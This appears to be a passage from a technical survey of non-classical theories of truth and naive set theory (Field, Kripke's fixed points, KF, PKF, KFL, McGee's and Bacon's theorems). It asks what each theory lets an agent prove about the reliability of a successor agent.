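Brady's extensionality rule doesn't always let us prove that two sets are equal, even when both provably contain everything. For any theorem B, {x : ⊤} and {x : B} are two such sets. To apply the rule to them, we need to prove ⊤ ↔ B, and without weakening we can't always get from B to ⊤ → B. Field and colleagues conclude that extensionality without weakening is "too weak to deserve the name".

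They then prove that adding weakening is disastrous. Their theorem assumes detachment, weakening, some routine rules for chaining conditionals and handling quantifiers, and the law (⊤ → ⊥) → ⊥. Let ∅ be {x : ⊥}, and let V be {x : ∅ = ∅}, which contains everything. Comprehension supplies a sentence K that is equivalent to k = ∅, where k is {x : K}. The proof then runs, slightly condensed:

1. K ↔ k = ∅, by **comprehension**.
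2. k = {x : k = ∅}, from line 1 by **extensionality**.
3. k = ∅ → (⊤ → ∅ = V), from line 2 by putting ∅ in place of k, with the help of **weakening**.
4. ∅ = V → (⊤ → ⊥), because ∅ belongs to V and would then belong to ∅.
5. ∅ = V → ⊥, from line 4 and the law (⊤ → ⊥) → ⊥.
6. k = ∅ → ⊥, from lines 3 and 5 and the same law.
7. K ↔ ⊥, from lines 1 and 6.
8. k = ∅, from line 7 by **extensionality**.
9. ⊥, from lines 6 and 8 by **detachment**.

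The proof is a version of Curry's paradox that replaces the conditional with an equation between sets. It doesn't use contraction, permutation or excluded middle.

One could reject the law (⊤ → ⊥) → ⊥, which fails in Brady's construction, where ⊤ → ⊥ has the value 1 at the first stage and ⊥ never does. But the law follows by weakening and contraposition from ¬(⊤ → ⊥), which means only that a truth does not imply an absurdity, and few logicians would want to give up ¬(⊤ → ⊥).

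A relevant logician will reply that weakening was never acceptable. Someone who accepts true contradictions has an even stronger reason to reject it if the conditional contraposes. Suppose B and ¬B are both theorems. Weakening gives ⊤ → B, contraposition gives ¬B → ⊥, and detachment gives ⊥. So the theorem shows that Brady's and Weber's theories can't strengthen their notion of equality in this way, not that the theories are trivial.

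Another proposal, from Jc Beall, Brady and others, was to express statements such as "all A are B" with a second conditional, (A ∧ t) → B, where t is a sentence that implies every theorem. This conditional allows weakening and doesn't contrapose. Weber's *Extensionality and restriction in naive set theory* (2010) shows that using this conditional to define equality makes the theory trivial. One way to see this is to let Q be the Russell sentence, so that Q and ¬Q are both theorems. By weakening, {x : Q} and {x : ⊤} have the same members, so they are equal. ∅ ∉ {x : Q} is a theorem because it is equivalent to ¬Q. Substituting equals then gives ∅ ∉ {x : ⊤}, which is equivalent to ⊥.

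The proof by Field and colleagues needs a term {x : A} for every condition, including conditions that already contain such terms. It does not cover theories in which a suitable set exists for each condition but there are no terms naming these sets. Nobody knows whether extensionality is consistent with such a theory in a reasonably strong logic. Incurvati (2025) returns to an older theory by Penelope Maddy, which has naive comprehension as rules of inference. Field and colleagues had noted that Maddy's theory lacks a conditional strong enough to state comprehension as a biconditional.

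As in contraction-free set theory, the weakness of extensionality probably matters little to an agent. The soundness argument is a bigger problem, because it still needs the law that detachment preserves truth, which would bring back Curry's paradox. An agent reasoning in DK can use detachment and check any proof its successor produces, but it can't use the soundness argument to show that proofs it hasn't seen are reliable.

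## Truth-value gaps: Kripke's construction and its axiomatic versions

Relevant logics add a special conditional that supports modus ponens but little else. Saul Kripke's 1975 theory of truth has no such conditional. In it, "if A then B" means only "not A, or B", and paradoxical sentences such as the Liar are neither true nor false. Like Priest's model for LP, Kripke's construction provides compositional truth over the standard numbers. How much an agent can prove this way depends on how much reasoning this weak conditional allows.

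### Building truth in stages

The construction begins by leaving "A is true" without a value for every sentence A. Equations between numbers have their usual values. The *strong Kleene* rules then settle as many compound sentences as they can:

- "Not A" is true if A is false, and false if A is true.
- "A and B" is true if both parts are true, and false if at least one part is false.
- "A or B" is true if at least one part is true, and false if both parts are false.
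- "For all n, A(n)" is true if every instance is true, and false if at least one instance is false.

Any other sentence has no value at this stage. If L is the Liar, "0 = 0 or L" is already true, because a disjunction with one true part is true.

At each later stage, "A is true" takes whatever value A received at an earlier stage, and the rules apply again. Stage ω comes after stages 1, 2, 3 and so on, and uses the values from all of them. The process then continues.

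| Sentence | When it gets a value |
|---|---|
| 0 = 0 | stage 1 (true) |
| "0 = 0" is true | stage 2 (true) |
| "0 = 1" is true | stage 2 (false) |
| However often one puts "it is true that" before 0 = 0, the result is true | stage ω (true) |
| The Liar: this sentence is not true | never |
| The truth-teller: this sentence is true | never |

None of the rules gives a sentence a value because some other sentence lacks one, so a sentence that gets a value keeps it at every later stage. Each stage before the last gives a value to at least one new sentence. There are more ordinals than sentences, so the process has to stop. From then on, A and "A is true" either have the same value or both have none. Logicians call such an assignment a *fixed point*.

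Starting with no truth values leads to the least fixed point, and every other fixed point agrees with all the values the least one assigns. The Liar, L, never gets a value, because "L is true" would need to have one first, which would require L to have had one earlier still. The truth-teller gets no value from this start for the same reason, but one can also start by making it true, which leads to a larger fixed point.

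Priest's model for LP uses the same process but starts from the opposite end, removing values in stages instead of adding them. Halbach and Nicolai show that one can give every gap in a model the value "both true and false" without changing which inferences are valid, provided that a valid inference must also carry falsity back from its conclusion to its premises. The choice between gaps and contradictions therefore does not affect the strength of the resulting theory.

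The numbers in a fixed point are standard, so the induction rule is sound for every formula, including those that contain the truth predicate. The proof of the induction step may use side assumptions any number of times, which the contraction-free systems could not allow.

The logic has no way to turn an inference into a sentence. Even "if A then A" can fail, and the T-schema holds only as two inferences, capture and release. Stern (2024), in *Adequate conditionals and Kripke's theory of truth*, points out that restricted quantifiers such as "every" and "most" are also hard to add. An agent needs sentences of this kind to judge a successor, for example "every inference that my successor draws from true sentences leads to a true sentence".

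### KF and PKF

No program can list exactly the sentences that are true in the least fixed point, so an agent needs axioms to reason about Kripke's truth predicate. The two standard axiom systems, KF and PKF, describe the same construction in different logics.

KF describes the construction from outside, in classical logic. It has one law for each strong Kleene rule, such as "a conjunction is true exactly when both parts are true" and "the negation of a conjunction is true exactly when the negation of at least one part is true". It omits the law "not A is true exactly when A is not true", because applying that law to the Liar, L, gives a contradiction. KF proves "L or not L", as any classical theory does, but it does not prove that this sentence is true. With the added axiom that no sentence is both true and false, KF proves L and also that L is not true.

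Volker Halbach and Leon Horsten introduced PKF in 2006 for people who find this split unacceptable. PKF uses a logic with truth-value gaps, and its laws of truth are rules of inference. In PKF, "A is not true" and "not A is true" are interchangeable, and PKF proves A exactly when it proves that A is true. Sentences of pure arithmetic obey classical logic.

Over the standard numbers, KF and PKF both allow exactly Kripke's fixed points as interpretations of truth. In *Supervaluation-Style Truth Revisited*, Dopico, Nicolai and Stern (2025) consider such a match a particularly compelling test of whether axioms capture a construction, but note that a theory like PKF may pass it trivially. By Halbach and Nicolai's theorem, described earlier, the two systems also agree about truth as long as induction does not apply to formulas containing T.

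### Why PKF stops at ω^ω

The limits on ramified truth given earlier, ε₀ for KF and ω^ω for PKF, come from how much transfinite induction each theory proves for formulas containing T.

Suppose that we can infer A(a) from the assumption that A holds of every ordinal below a. Ordinary induction then shows that if A holds everywhere below some b, it also holds below b + 1, b + 2 and so on. This gives the inference

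A holds everywhere below b ⇒ A holds everywhere below b + ω.

We can use this inference as the step in another ordinary induction, which takes us from b to b + ω·2, b + ω·3 and eventually b + ω². Doing this n times gets us to b + ωⁿ, so PKF can prove transfinite induction up to ωⁿ for any particular n. The proof uses no law of truth. *Iterated reflection principles over full disquotational truth* points out that arithmetic in the same logic already proves this when T is a new symbol with no axioms of its own.

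Reaching ω^ω means covering every n at once, by an induction on n. The induction formula would have to be

for every b, if A holds everywhere below b, then A holds everywhere below b + ωⁿ.

To prove this conditional, one assumes that A holds everywhere below b, derives the conclusion and discharges the assumption. When "if" means "not … or …", discharging an assumption requires excluded middle for that assumption, which PKF lacks for formulas containing T. KF allows this step, and Gentzen's method, which uses formulas of this kind repeatedly, reaches every ordinal below ε₀ there.

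A sentence is determinate if either it or its negation is true. Both theories prove that if all sentences at lower levels of the ramified hierarchy are determinate, so are the sentences at the next level. Transfinite induction up to an ordinal therefore shows that all sentences at levels up to that ordinal are determinate. The truth predicate behaves classically on determinate sentences, so this induction gives the theory the corresponding levels of truth.

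The difference also affects pure arithmetic. Let φ₀(a) be ω^a, let φ₁ list the ordinals that φ₀ leaves unchanged, let φ₂ list those that φ₁ leaves unchanged, and so on. Peano arithmetic proves transfinite induction for arithmetical formulas only below φ₁(0), which is ε₀. PKF proves it below φ_ω(0), and KF proves it below the much larger φ_ε₀(0). KF also proves that PKF is consistent.

### Is the cost acceptable?

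The usual defence of PKF is that it doesn't affect mathematics and the sciences, since classical logic still holds for sentences that don't mention truth, and that only some philosophers need an unrestricted truth predicate. Halbach and Nicolai reply that the theorems PKF misses are arithmetical and don't mention truth. Using the theory of truth to prove these theorems doesn't make them part of that theory, just as a claim in physics is still physics when establishing it takes mathematics.

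The missing theorems matter more for an agent than this exchange suggests. They include PKF's own consistency and *reflection principles* for PKF, which state that what PKF proves is correct. An agent choosing a successor wants theorems of this kind.

In 1986, William Reinhardt proposed getting the benefits of both systems by treating KF as an instrument. A reasoner would use classical logic freely but accept a sentence A only when KF proves that A is true. Halbach and Horsten's results count against this, because KF proves more sentences true than PKF can prove. Castaldo and Stern (2020), in *KF, PKF, and Reinhardt's Program*, defend the proposal by comparing inferences instead of single sentences. For suitably matched versions of the two theories, the PKF version allows the same inferences that the KF version proves to preserve truth. The matched theories then have the same strength, so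 using KF as an instrument is justified for those versions.

The matching versions can include more transfinite induction than PKF itself proves. Nicolai showed that adding the missing induction as an assumption, for ordinals below ε₀ and formulas containing T, makes PKF prove exactly the sentences that KF proves true.

In *The Power of Naive Truth*, Field adds a predicate instead. Fischer and colleagues describe it as a predicate for "classicality", which marks sentences that obey classical logic, and report that it gives PKF the strength of KF. Such a predicate would help because, if claims about which sentences are classical obey excluded middle, Gentzen's proof applies to the formula "every sentence at level a is classical", even though it doesn't apply to formulas containing T in general, and that formula is enough to build the levels of truth.

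Castaldo's *On the Costs of Classical Logic* (2021), a reply to Halbach and Nicolai, compares KF and PKF strictly as axiomatizations of Kripke's construction. KF falls short by that standard because it proves "L or not L", which is not true in Kripke's least fixed point.

### Adding a conditional

Fischer, Nicolai and Dopico supply the missing conditional by basing their theory, KFL, on Hannes Leitgeb's logic HYPE. HYPE keeps PKF's negation and adds a conditional like the one in intuitionistic logic.

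The conditional A → B holds at a fixed point if, at that fixed point and at every larger one, B holds whenever A does. "If A then A" is therefore always true, even when A is the Liar. B follows from A and A → B, and one can prove A → B by assuming A and deriving B. So one can state the inference from "A holds everywhere below b" to "A holds everywhere below b + ωⁿ" as a sentence and use it in an induction on n.

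Gentzen's proof then works almost unchanged. Its formula A′(a) lets one extend A from everything below b to everything below b + ω^a. Suppose A′(c) holds for every c below a. Any ordinal below b + ω^a is below b + ω^c·n for some such c and some number n. By ordinary induction on n, applying A′(c) n times, starting from b, extends A that far, so A′(a) holds. KFL therefore proves transfinite induction below ε₀ and all the arithmetical theorems of KF.

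In KFL the T-schema is a real biconditional, so L ↔ T⟨L⟩ is a theorem. But the schema covers only sentences that don't contain the new conditional. Extending it to all sentences would lead to Curry's paradox, because the conditional obeys contraction and detachment.

Fischer and colleagues offer two reasons why this restriction might be natural. The first is Leitgeb's view that the truth of a sentence depends on a single fixed point, whereas a conditional depends on many, so applying the same truth predicate to conditionals would be a category mistake. The second is that the conditional can be seen as a replacement for PKF's inferences. Nobody expects PKF's truth predicate to apply to inferences, and on this view the conditional is likewise a tool for stating the laws of truth. Either way, the language with the conditional works as a metalanguage for the language without it, which is a mild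 version of the Tarskian hierarchy that naive truth was supposed to make unnecessary.

A stronger version of KFL adds a letter P that stands for an arbitrary condition, and a rule for replacing P in any arithmetical theorem with a formula that provably obeys excluded middle. This version reaches Γ₀, as does the corresponding extension of KF.

Stern's 2024 paper constructs Kripkean models for a language with a conditional. The conditional's truth conditions are again close to those of intuitionistic logic, so Curry's paradox rules out the full T-schema for this conditional too.

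### Supervaluations

Some of the latest work concerns classical truths that strong Kleene logic leaves without a value, such as "L or not L". Kripke suggested *supervaluations* as a remedy, where a sentence is true if it is classically true under every acceptable way of extending the truth predicate. "L or not L" is then true, although neither L nor "not L" is.

This removes a law that the soundness argument relies on, since a true disjunction no longer needs a true part. Dopico and colleagues explain that no axioms can single out the supervaluational fixed points over the standard numbers, because the definition of those fixed points is too complex. Stern proposed a simpler substitute in 2018. The 2025 paper gives counterexamples to some of that proposal's main claims and repairs it in two ways. In one, truth fails to commute with "for all". In the other, a disjunction can count as true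 even though neither part is true and the disjunction isn't a truth of logic or arithmetic. *Supervaluations, truth, and intuitionistic logic* (2025) extends the idea to intuitionistic logic, for mathematicians who don't accept classical truths.

### Can a theory trust itself?

Another part of the debate is closer to what an agent needs. Fischer, Horsten and Nicolai proposed in 2021 that a theory of truth deserves trust only if it is consistent with the statement that all its theorems are true. This is weaker than requiring the theory to prove the statement, which is impossible by Gödel's theorem.

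Brocci and Leigh (2026), in *Minimising disquotational truth*, report that KF fails the test. The argument needs only KF's logic and its laws of truth:

1. L ∨ ¬L, by **excluded middle**.
2. T⟨L ∨ ¬L⟩, from line 1 and the assumption that all theorems of KF are true.
3. T⟨L⟩ ∨ T⟨¬L⟩, from line 2 by the **compositional law** for "or".
4. T⟨L⟩ ↔ T⟨¬L⟩, because L is the sentence ¬T⟨L⟩, and KF treats the truth of "L is not true" as the truth of ¬L.
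5. T⟨L⟩ ∧ T⟨¬L⟩, from lines 3 and 4.

If KF includes the axiom that no sentence is both true and false, this is a contradiction. Otherwise the Liar is both true and false. An agent that uses KF should therefore not assume that a successor with the same theory proves only true sentences.

This is less serious for an agent than it sounds, because all theorems of KF hold in Kripke's models over the standard numbers, even those that the models don't count as true. So the agent can safely add the soundness schema □A → A for KF, provided that it doesn't use "A is true" as an intermediate step. The resulting theory is stronger than KF because it assumes KF's soundness.

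The non-classical theory that Fischer, Horsten and Nicolai prefer passes their test because it never proves "L or not L". It has little more than the two inferences between A and "A is true", and even with full induction it proves no new arithmetic. To strengthen it, they add a reflection principle, then one for the enlarged theory, and so on, until the hierarchy reaches Γ₀.

Brocci and Leigh object that truth contributes very little to the arithmetical strength of this hierarchy, since adding reflection principles directly to Peano arithmetic gives essentially the same arithmetical theorems. The objection seems right, and it applies equally to agents. A parent agent that is allowed to assume its successor's theory is reliable doesn't need a non-classical theory of truth to do so.

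Brocci and Leigh's own proposal returns to classical logic. It starts from the theory PUTB, which restricts the T-schema to *positive* sentences, those in which "true" occurs only under an even number of negations. This restriction excludes the Liar. PUTB with full induction has the same arithmetical theorems as KF, and Brocci and Leigh argue that PUTB escapes the objection about trust. They then allow *cyclic proofs*, in which a branch may loop back to an earlier line if the loops meet a condition that ensures the circular reasoning amounts to a legitimate induction.

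The new theory, CPUTB, is sound for the least fixed point of the positive T-schema. It proves the same arithmetical sentences as ID₁, a theory of inductive definitions whose strength is well beyond Γ₀. So the strongest of these theories is classical, and its strength comes from a better form of induction.

### What an agent could prove about a successor

None of these theories lets an agent prove that a successor with the same theory is reliable. Goals about programs are arithmetical, and PKF and KFL both use classical logic for arithmetic, so Löb's theorem applies unchanged.

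In PKF, the soundness argument fails even for the inference from L to L. To show that every inference of the successor preserves truth, the parent would have to prove "if L is true, then L is true", but in PKF that sentence has the same gap as L. Restricting the argument to the successor's theorems doesn't avoid the problem, because their proofs use inferences from assumptions that may lack a value.

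KFL can express that an inference preserves truth, whether or not its parts have truth values. But a successor that also uses KFL will prove sentences containing the new conditional, and the parent's truth predicate doesn't cover those sentences.

A parent can more easily trust a successor that uses a weaker theory. With full induction, a parent that uses PKF can prove the soundness of Peano arithmetic, and of ramified truth up to any level below ω^ω, because all the sentences involved are determinate. When a successor that uses one of these theories proves A, the parent can then conclude A. A parent that uses KF or KFL can do the same for ramified truth up to any level below ε₀. It can also trust a successor that uses PKF for arithmetical goals, because KF proves the reflection principles for PKF and KFL has the same arithmetical theorems as KF.

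These agents also avoid the procrastination paradox. Everything they prove about programs is true of the standard numbers, so if one proves that some later agent will press the button, some later agent does press it.

An agent that reasons with ramified truth up to some level can still approve only successors at lower levels, and the same restriction applies to each successor. The ordinals allow longer chains than the descent from S₇ to S₀. An agent at level ω, for instance, can approve a successor at level 10 or at level 10 million. But every descending sequence of ordinals is finite, so after finitely many generations there is no lower level left.

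## Field's conditional and the laws that rule out standard numbers

Kripke's construction keeps the standard numbers but turns the T-schema into a pair of inferences. KFL restores the schema as a biconditional, though only for sentences without the new conditional. Hartry Field found a conditional that obeys modus ponens and makes the schema hold for every sentence, including those that contain the conditional. He presented it in *A revenge-immune solution to the semantic paradoxes* (2003) and developed it in *Saving Truth from Paradox* (2008).

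### Two nested processes

Field combined Kripke's stages with a method of repeated revision that Anil Gupta and Hans Herzberger had discovered independently. Standefer (2015) sets out the rules in *On artifacts and truth-preservation*. Sentences take the value 1, ½ or 0, where ½ marks a sentence that Kripke's rules leave unsettled. The construction uses the standard numbers throughout.

The inner process is Kripke's. It takes the values of all conditionals as given and builds the least fixed point for truth on top of them. The outer process revises the conditionals:

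- At stage 0, every conditional has the value ½.
- At each next stage, A → B has the value 1 if A's value was no higher than B's at the stage before, and 0 otherwise.
- At a limit stage such as ω, a conditional whose value has stopped changing keeps that value. Any other conditional gets ½.

After each revision, the inner process starts again from the new values. In Brady's similar construction for naive sets, a conditional that loses the value 1 never regains it. Field's rule depends only on the previous stage, so a conditional can lose and regain that value indefinitely.

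A sentence has the *ultimate value* 1 if its value is 1 at every stage from some point on, and similarly for 0. Otherwise its ultimate value is ½. A sentence holds if its ultimate value is 1.

Let K be the Curry sentence "if this sentence is true, then 0 = 1", and let J be 0 = 0 → K.

| Stage | 0 | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 | … | ω | ω + 1 | Ultimate value |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| K | ½ | 0 | 1 | 0 | 1 | 0 | … | ½ | 0 | ½ |
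| J | ½ | 0 | 0 | 1 | 0 | 1 | … | ½ | 0 | ½ |
| K → J | ½ | 1 | 1 | 0 | 1 | 0 | … | ½ | 1 | ½ |
| J → K | ½ | 1 | 1 | 1 | 0 | 1 | … | ½ | 1 | ½ |

At stage 0, K has the value ½, which is higher than the value of 0 = 1, so K drops to 0 at stage 1. The value of its antecedent is then no higher than that of its consequent, so K rises to 1 at stage 2, and so on.

The T-schema holds because A and T⟨A⟩ have the same value at every stage. Modus ponens is valid because B settles at 1 whenever A and A → B both do. Contraction fails because K → (K → 0 = 1) holds but K → 0 = 1 does not. The first holds because K and K → 0 = 1 always have the same value.

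In *New Grounds for Naïve Truth Theory*, Yablo reports Field's proof that the ultimate values form one of Kripke's fixed points. Truth therefore commutes with the connectives and quantifiers. It also commutes with the new conditional, since T⟨A → B⟩ and T⟨A⟩ → T⟨B⟩ have the same value at every stage. Łukasiewicz logic cannot combine the T-schema, these general laws and the standard numbers. LP can combine them, but modus ponens fails for its conditional.

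### What the conditional gives up

Several familiar laws fail besides contraction. Excluded middle fails for the Liar, as in Kripke's theory. Conditional proof fails because one can derive 0 = 1 from K, although K → 0 = 1 doesn't hold. One may infer B → A from A, but A → (B → A) isn't a law, as the row for K → J shows. Permutation fails too. J → (0 = 0 → K) holds because it is just J → J, but the permuted form, 0 = 0 → (J → K), never settles.

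Induction still holds as a rule for all formulas. If A(0) and every A(n) → A(n+1) hold, modus ponens gives A(n) for each standard number, and there are no other numbers. As in Kripke's theory, the proof of the step may reuse side assumptions.

The induction axiom, however, can fail. Let A(n) be "n = 0 or K". Then A(0) is true, the step from 0 to 1 has the same value as J, and all later steps amount to K → K. The conclusion, that A holds of every number, has the same value as K. So the axiom for A amounts to J → K, which doesn't hold. An agent could use induction wherever it had proved the step, but it couldn't adopt the axiom for every formula about truth.

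The agent would also need a list of axioms, but no list captures the whole logic. In *Field's Logic of Truth*, Vann McGee places the set of valid sentences at a level called Π¹₂, which makes it far more complex than the set of all arithmetical truths. To find out whether a law is valid, one has to search for a model in which it fails, and the search is not guaranteed to succeed.

Any system of axioms that the construction satisfies proves only true arithmetical sentences, because the construction uses the standard numbers. If the system includes PKF's rules for truth and induction, it proves at least as much arithmetic as PKF. How much the conditional adds seems to be unknown. Gentzen's proof needs conditional proof, so it doesn't carry over as it did in KFL.

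Some of the construction's verdicts depend on its arbitrary starting point. Yablo considers a sentence F of the form "if (A → A), then F is true". Since A → A is a logical truth, F amounts to "this sentence is true", which nothing seems to settle. Both sides of F have the value ½ at stage 0, so F gets 1 at stage 1 and keeps it. If A → A is replaced with 0 = 0, the sentence gets 0 and keeps that value, and an agent has no reason to believe either verdict.

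### Inferences that the theory says don't preserve truth

Like other naive theories, Field's can't prove that detachment preserves truth, so the soundness argument fails. Field considered this tolerable because his theory only leaves such claims unproved, whereas rival theories disprove some of them.

Standefer argues that Field's theory denies some of them too. Let "determinately A" abbreviate "A, and not (A → not A)". This operator was one of the theory's attractions because it lets us say that the Liar is not determinately true, which we can't say in Kripke's language. Let Q be the sentence "this sentence is not determinately true". We may infer "determinately A" from any A, so Q leads to a contradiction, and from there to 0 = 1.

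The value of Q alternates between ½ and 1, so it is always higher than the value of 0 = 1. "If Q is true, then 0 = 1 is true" therefore has the ultimate value 0, and the theory asserts its negation. An agent using the theory would accept the inference from Q to 0 = 1 while also accepting that it doesn't preserve truth. This doesn't make any of the theory's theorems false, because Q isn't a theorem, but the agent can't endorse all its successor's inferences.

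"Everything my successor proves is true" also has the form "all A are B", which is hard to handle in naive theories of truth. Field, in *Indicative Conditionals, Restricted Quantification, and Naive Truth*, wants it to be a law that if a thing is A and all A are B, then it is B. He uses one conditional to express "all A are B" and another for the outer "if". The outer one resembles Robert Stalnaker's and David Lewis's conditionals, which are true when the consequent holds in the situations closest to ours where the antecedent holds.

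With Field's conditional, one can't generally infer "if C then B" from "if C then A" and "if C, then if A then B", because replacing A with C would give contraction. The inference can remain valid for sentences that are simply true or false. These include a successor's theorems about programs, so a parent could reason normally about them, but Löb's theorem applies to them too.

Full induction gives an agent some trust in its own axioms. McGee points out that ordinary mathematics proves every instance of "if A is provable in pure logic, then A", by induction on the length of proofs. A parent that reasons in Peano arithmetic can therefore rely on a successor that uses only finitely many of the parent's axioms. If the successor derives A from those axioms, then pure logic proves that their conjunction implies A. The parent can accept that implication, and it already accepts the axioms, so it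 can accept A.

Field had objected that a theory with finitely many axioms can't prove all these instances, and that one can extend any theory of the relevant kind to a finitely axiomatized one without adding theorems in the old vocabulary. McGee replies that the extended theory has only a restricted form of induction. The reply seems right, but it favours classical logic as much as Field's logic, and neither logic gives a parent the same assurance about all of its infinitely many axioms at once.

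### Moving "for some" out of a conditional

Field's conditional obeys far fewer laws than Łukasiewicz's. Bacon identified a law that would rule out the standard numbers if it were added. The law lets one infer "for some x, (A → B(x))" from "A → for some x, B(x)" when x doesn't occur in A.

Write ⊥ for a sentence that implies everything. Let C₀ be G → ⊥, let C₁ be G → C₀, and in general let Cₙ₊₁ be G → Cₙ. The diagonal lemma supplies a sentence G equivalent to "for some n, Cₙ is true". An ordinary Curry sentence implies an absurdity after one use, whereas G requires only that some number of uses be enough. Then:

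1. T⟨G⟩ → for some n, T⟨Cₙ⟩, by the choice of G and naive truth.
2. For some n, (T⟨G⟩ → T⟨Cₙ⟩), from line 1 by the **law about "for some"**.
3. For some n, T⟨G → Cₙ⟩, from line 2 by the **compositional rule** for →.
4. For some n, T⟨Cₙ₊₁⟩, from line 3 by the definition of the sentences Cₙ.
5. G, from line 4 by the choice of G.

Yatabe's collapse proof for fuzzy sets begins the same way. Here, G is a theorem, so assuming C₇ lets us detach G eight times and reach ⊥. Each particular Cₙ similarly leads to ⊥, yet the theory proves that some Cₙ is true.

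Bacon calls this *weak* ω-inconsistency. It doesn't exclude standard numbers by itself, because in a logic with degrees of truth, "for some n" can be fully true while each instance is slightly less than fully true. Standard numbers are excluded if the theory has the *strong* form, meaning that it proves A(n) for each particular n and also proves that, for some n, A(n) implies ⊥. Bacon derives the strong form for any logic that has a strong "and", and Restall's theorem about Łukasiewicz logic follows.

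The construction shows how Field avoids this. At stage 1, C₀ has the value 0 and all the other Cₙ have the value 1. C₁ changes to 0 at stage 2, C₂ at stage 3, and so on. At every finite stage after stage 0, only finitely many of the Cₙ have the value 0, so some Cₙ still has the value 1, and so does G. At stage ω, all the Cₙ have the value 0, and so does G. The pattern then begins again, so G never settles on a value and isn't a theorem.

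Bacon looked for stronger logics without the law and found two fragments of Łukasiewicz logic. Both allow chaining, permutation and A → (B → A), and contain the conditional part of Field's logic. BCKN adds the principle that ¬¬A implies A, while BCKD adds *Dummett's axiom*, "(A → B) or (B → A)", which makes the truth values form a single line.

Bacon shows that BCKN lacks the law by using six values, two of which, b and c, are incomparable. The lowest value above both is a. If A has the value a, B(0) has b and B(1) has c, then "for some x, B(x)" also has the value a, so A implies it completely. But A doesn't completely imply B(0) or B(1), and "for some x, (A → B(x))" has only the value a.

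For BCKD, the values run from 0 to 1, and A → B has the value 1 if A's value is no higher than B's, and otherwise the value of B. Suppose A has the value ½ and the values of B(0), B(1), B(2), ... climb towards ½ without reaching it. Then "if A, then for some x, B(x)" has the value 1, but each A → B(n) has a value below ½.

Bacon writes that the two fragments together do have the law. That seems to require the whole of Łukasiewicz logic, because a conditional can satisfy all the listed laws and still break this one. For example, let A → B have the value 1 if *a* ≤ *b*, and otherwise the larger of 1 − *a* and *b*. If A has the value 0.8 and the values of B(n) climb towards 0.8 without reaching it, then "for some n, (A → B(n))" has only the value 0.8. This is a model of IMTL, which lacks the law, as Yatabe noted. Łukasiewicz logic validates the law because its conditional is continuous, so the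 value of A → B(n) approaches 1 as the value of B(n) approaches that of A. This continuity, which also let Brouwer's theorem supply truth values, therefore helps to rule out the standard numbers.

Neither of Bacon's models can support a naive truth predicate, because one has finitely many values and the conditional in the other obeys contraction. The models show only that the fragments don't prove the law. Bacon leaves open whether either fragment is compatible with naive truth over the standard numbers.

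Others have tried to narrow the gap by constructing new conditionals. Bacon (2013), in *A New Conditional for Naive Truth Theory*, uses Banach's theorem that a function shrinking all distances by a fixed factor has exactly one fixed point. The resulting logic has a standard model and validates some principles that revision methods had not validated. *Sorites, Curry and Suitable Models* (2020) presents a fuzzy approach that avoids the standard proofs of ω-inconsistency, which is weaker than having a standard model.

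### McGee's theorem

Classical logic includes the law about "for some", but classical theories restrict naive truth, so Bacon's proof doesn't apply to them. McGee had proved a counterpart for classical theories in 1985. Fjellstad (2016), in *ω-Inconsistency without Cuts and Nonstandard Models*, restates the conditions. The theory must contain basic arithmetic and satisfy the following:

- **Capture for theorems:** if it proves A, it proves T⟨A⟩.
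- **Consistency:** it proves T⟨¬A⟩ → ¬T⟨A⟩.
- **Distribution:** it proves T⟨A → B⟩ → (T⟨A⟩ → T⟨B⟩).
- **Generalization:** it proves that if A(n) is true for every number n, then "for all n, A(n)" is true.

The proof uses a sentence M equivalent to "some Mₙ is not true", where M₀ is M and each Mₙ₊₁ is "Mₙ is true".

1. Suppose that every Mₙ is true.
2. Then for every n, "Mₙ is true" is true, since that sentence is Mₙ₊₁.
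3. So "every Mₙ is true" is true, from line 2 by **generalization**.
4. M is true, from line 1, so "some Mₙ is not true" is true, by **capture for theorems** and **distribution**.
5. Lines 3 and 4 contradict **consistency**, so some Mₙ is not true.
6. M, from line 5.

M is now a theorem. By capture, so are "M is true", "'M is true' is true", and so on. The theory therefore proves that each of M₀, M₁, M₂ and so on is true, but it also proves that at least one of them is not true.

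The Friedman–Sheard theory, FS, satisfies all four conditions. It can prove by ordinary arithmetic that every Mₙ is one of its theorems, so it refutes its own soundness. KF avoids this because it lacks capture for some of its theorems, including "L or not L", and PKF avoids it because it isn't classical.

Fjellstad observes that McGee's conditions are those of the standard logic of obligation, with "is true" in place of "ought to be", so they are not specific to truth. They are also natural requirements on an ideal reasoner's beliefs, and a reasoner that meets them all will have ω-inconsistent beliefs about its own beliefs.

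### Zardini's quantifiers and non-transitive truth

A theory with a strong enough rule for "for some" can't avoid inconsistency by allowing non-standard numbers. Elia Zardini's 2011 contraction-free theory of truth treats "for some n" as an infinitely long strong "or". Its rule for using such a statement has infinitely many premises. If each instance leads to an absurdity, so does the whole statement, so any ω-inconsistent theory with this rule is also inconsistent.

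Zardini had offered a consistency proof, but Fjellstad and Olsen report that Fjellstad found an error in it. Da Ré and Rosenblatt had already used Bacon's sentence in 2018 to show that the theory becomes inconsistent when self-reference is obtained through arithmetic. Fjellstad and Olsen then simplified the argument with a relative of McGee's sentence, N, which is equivalent to "no Nₙ is true", where N₀ is N and Nₙ₊₁ is "Nₙ is true".

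1. If some Nₙ is true, then N₁ is true, or N₂ is true, or N₃ is true, and so on, because each "Nₙ is true" implies "Nₙ₊₁ is true".
2. So either no Nₙ is true, or N₁ is true, or N₂ is true, and so on, by **excluded middle**.
3. "No Nₙ is true" is equivalent to N, which gives "N₀ is true". So some Nₙ is true.
4. This refutes N, and so refutes "N₀ is true", "N₁ is true" and each later one.
5. So it's not the case that some Nₙ is true, by the **infinite rule**.

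No line of the argument uses an assumption twice. It relies instead on the fact that adding one more alternative to an infinite list gives an infinite list of the same kind. Fjellstad and Olsen suggest that adding names for non-standard numbers might block the argument, because the premises for 0, 1, 2 and so on would no longer cover every case. This would preserve consistency by giving up the standard numbers. It also wouldn't block the earlier contradiction, which comes from quantifiers whose variable doesn't occur in the sentence and needs no arithmetic.

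The main non-transitive theory, STT, keeps every classical inference and lets T⟨A⟩ replace A anywhere, but it doesn't let one chain inferences freely. It uses Kripke's fixed points over the standard numbers. An argument is valid if the conclusion has at least the value ½ whenever all the premises have the value 1. The Liar has the value ½, so the Liar and its negation are both theorems, but one can't combine them to derive 0 = 1.

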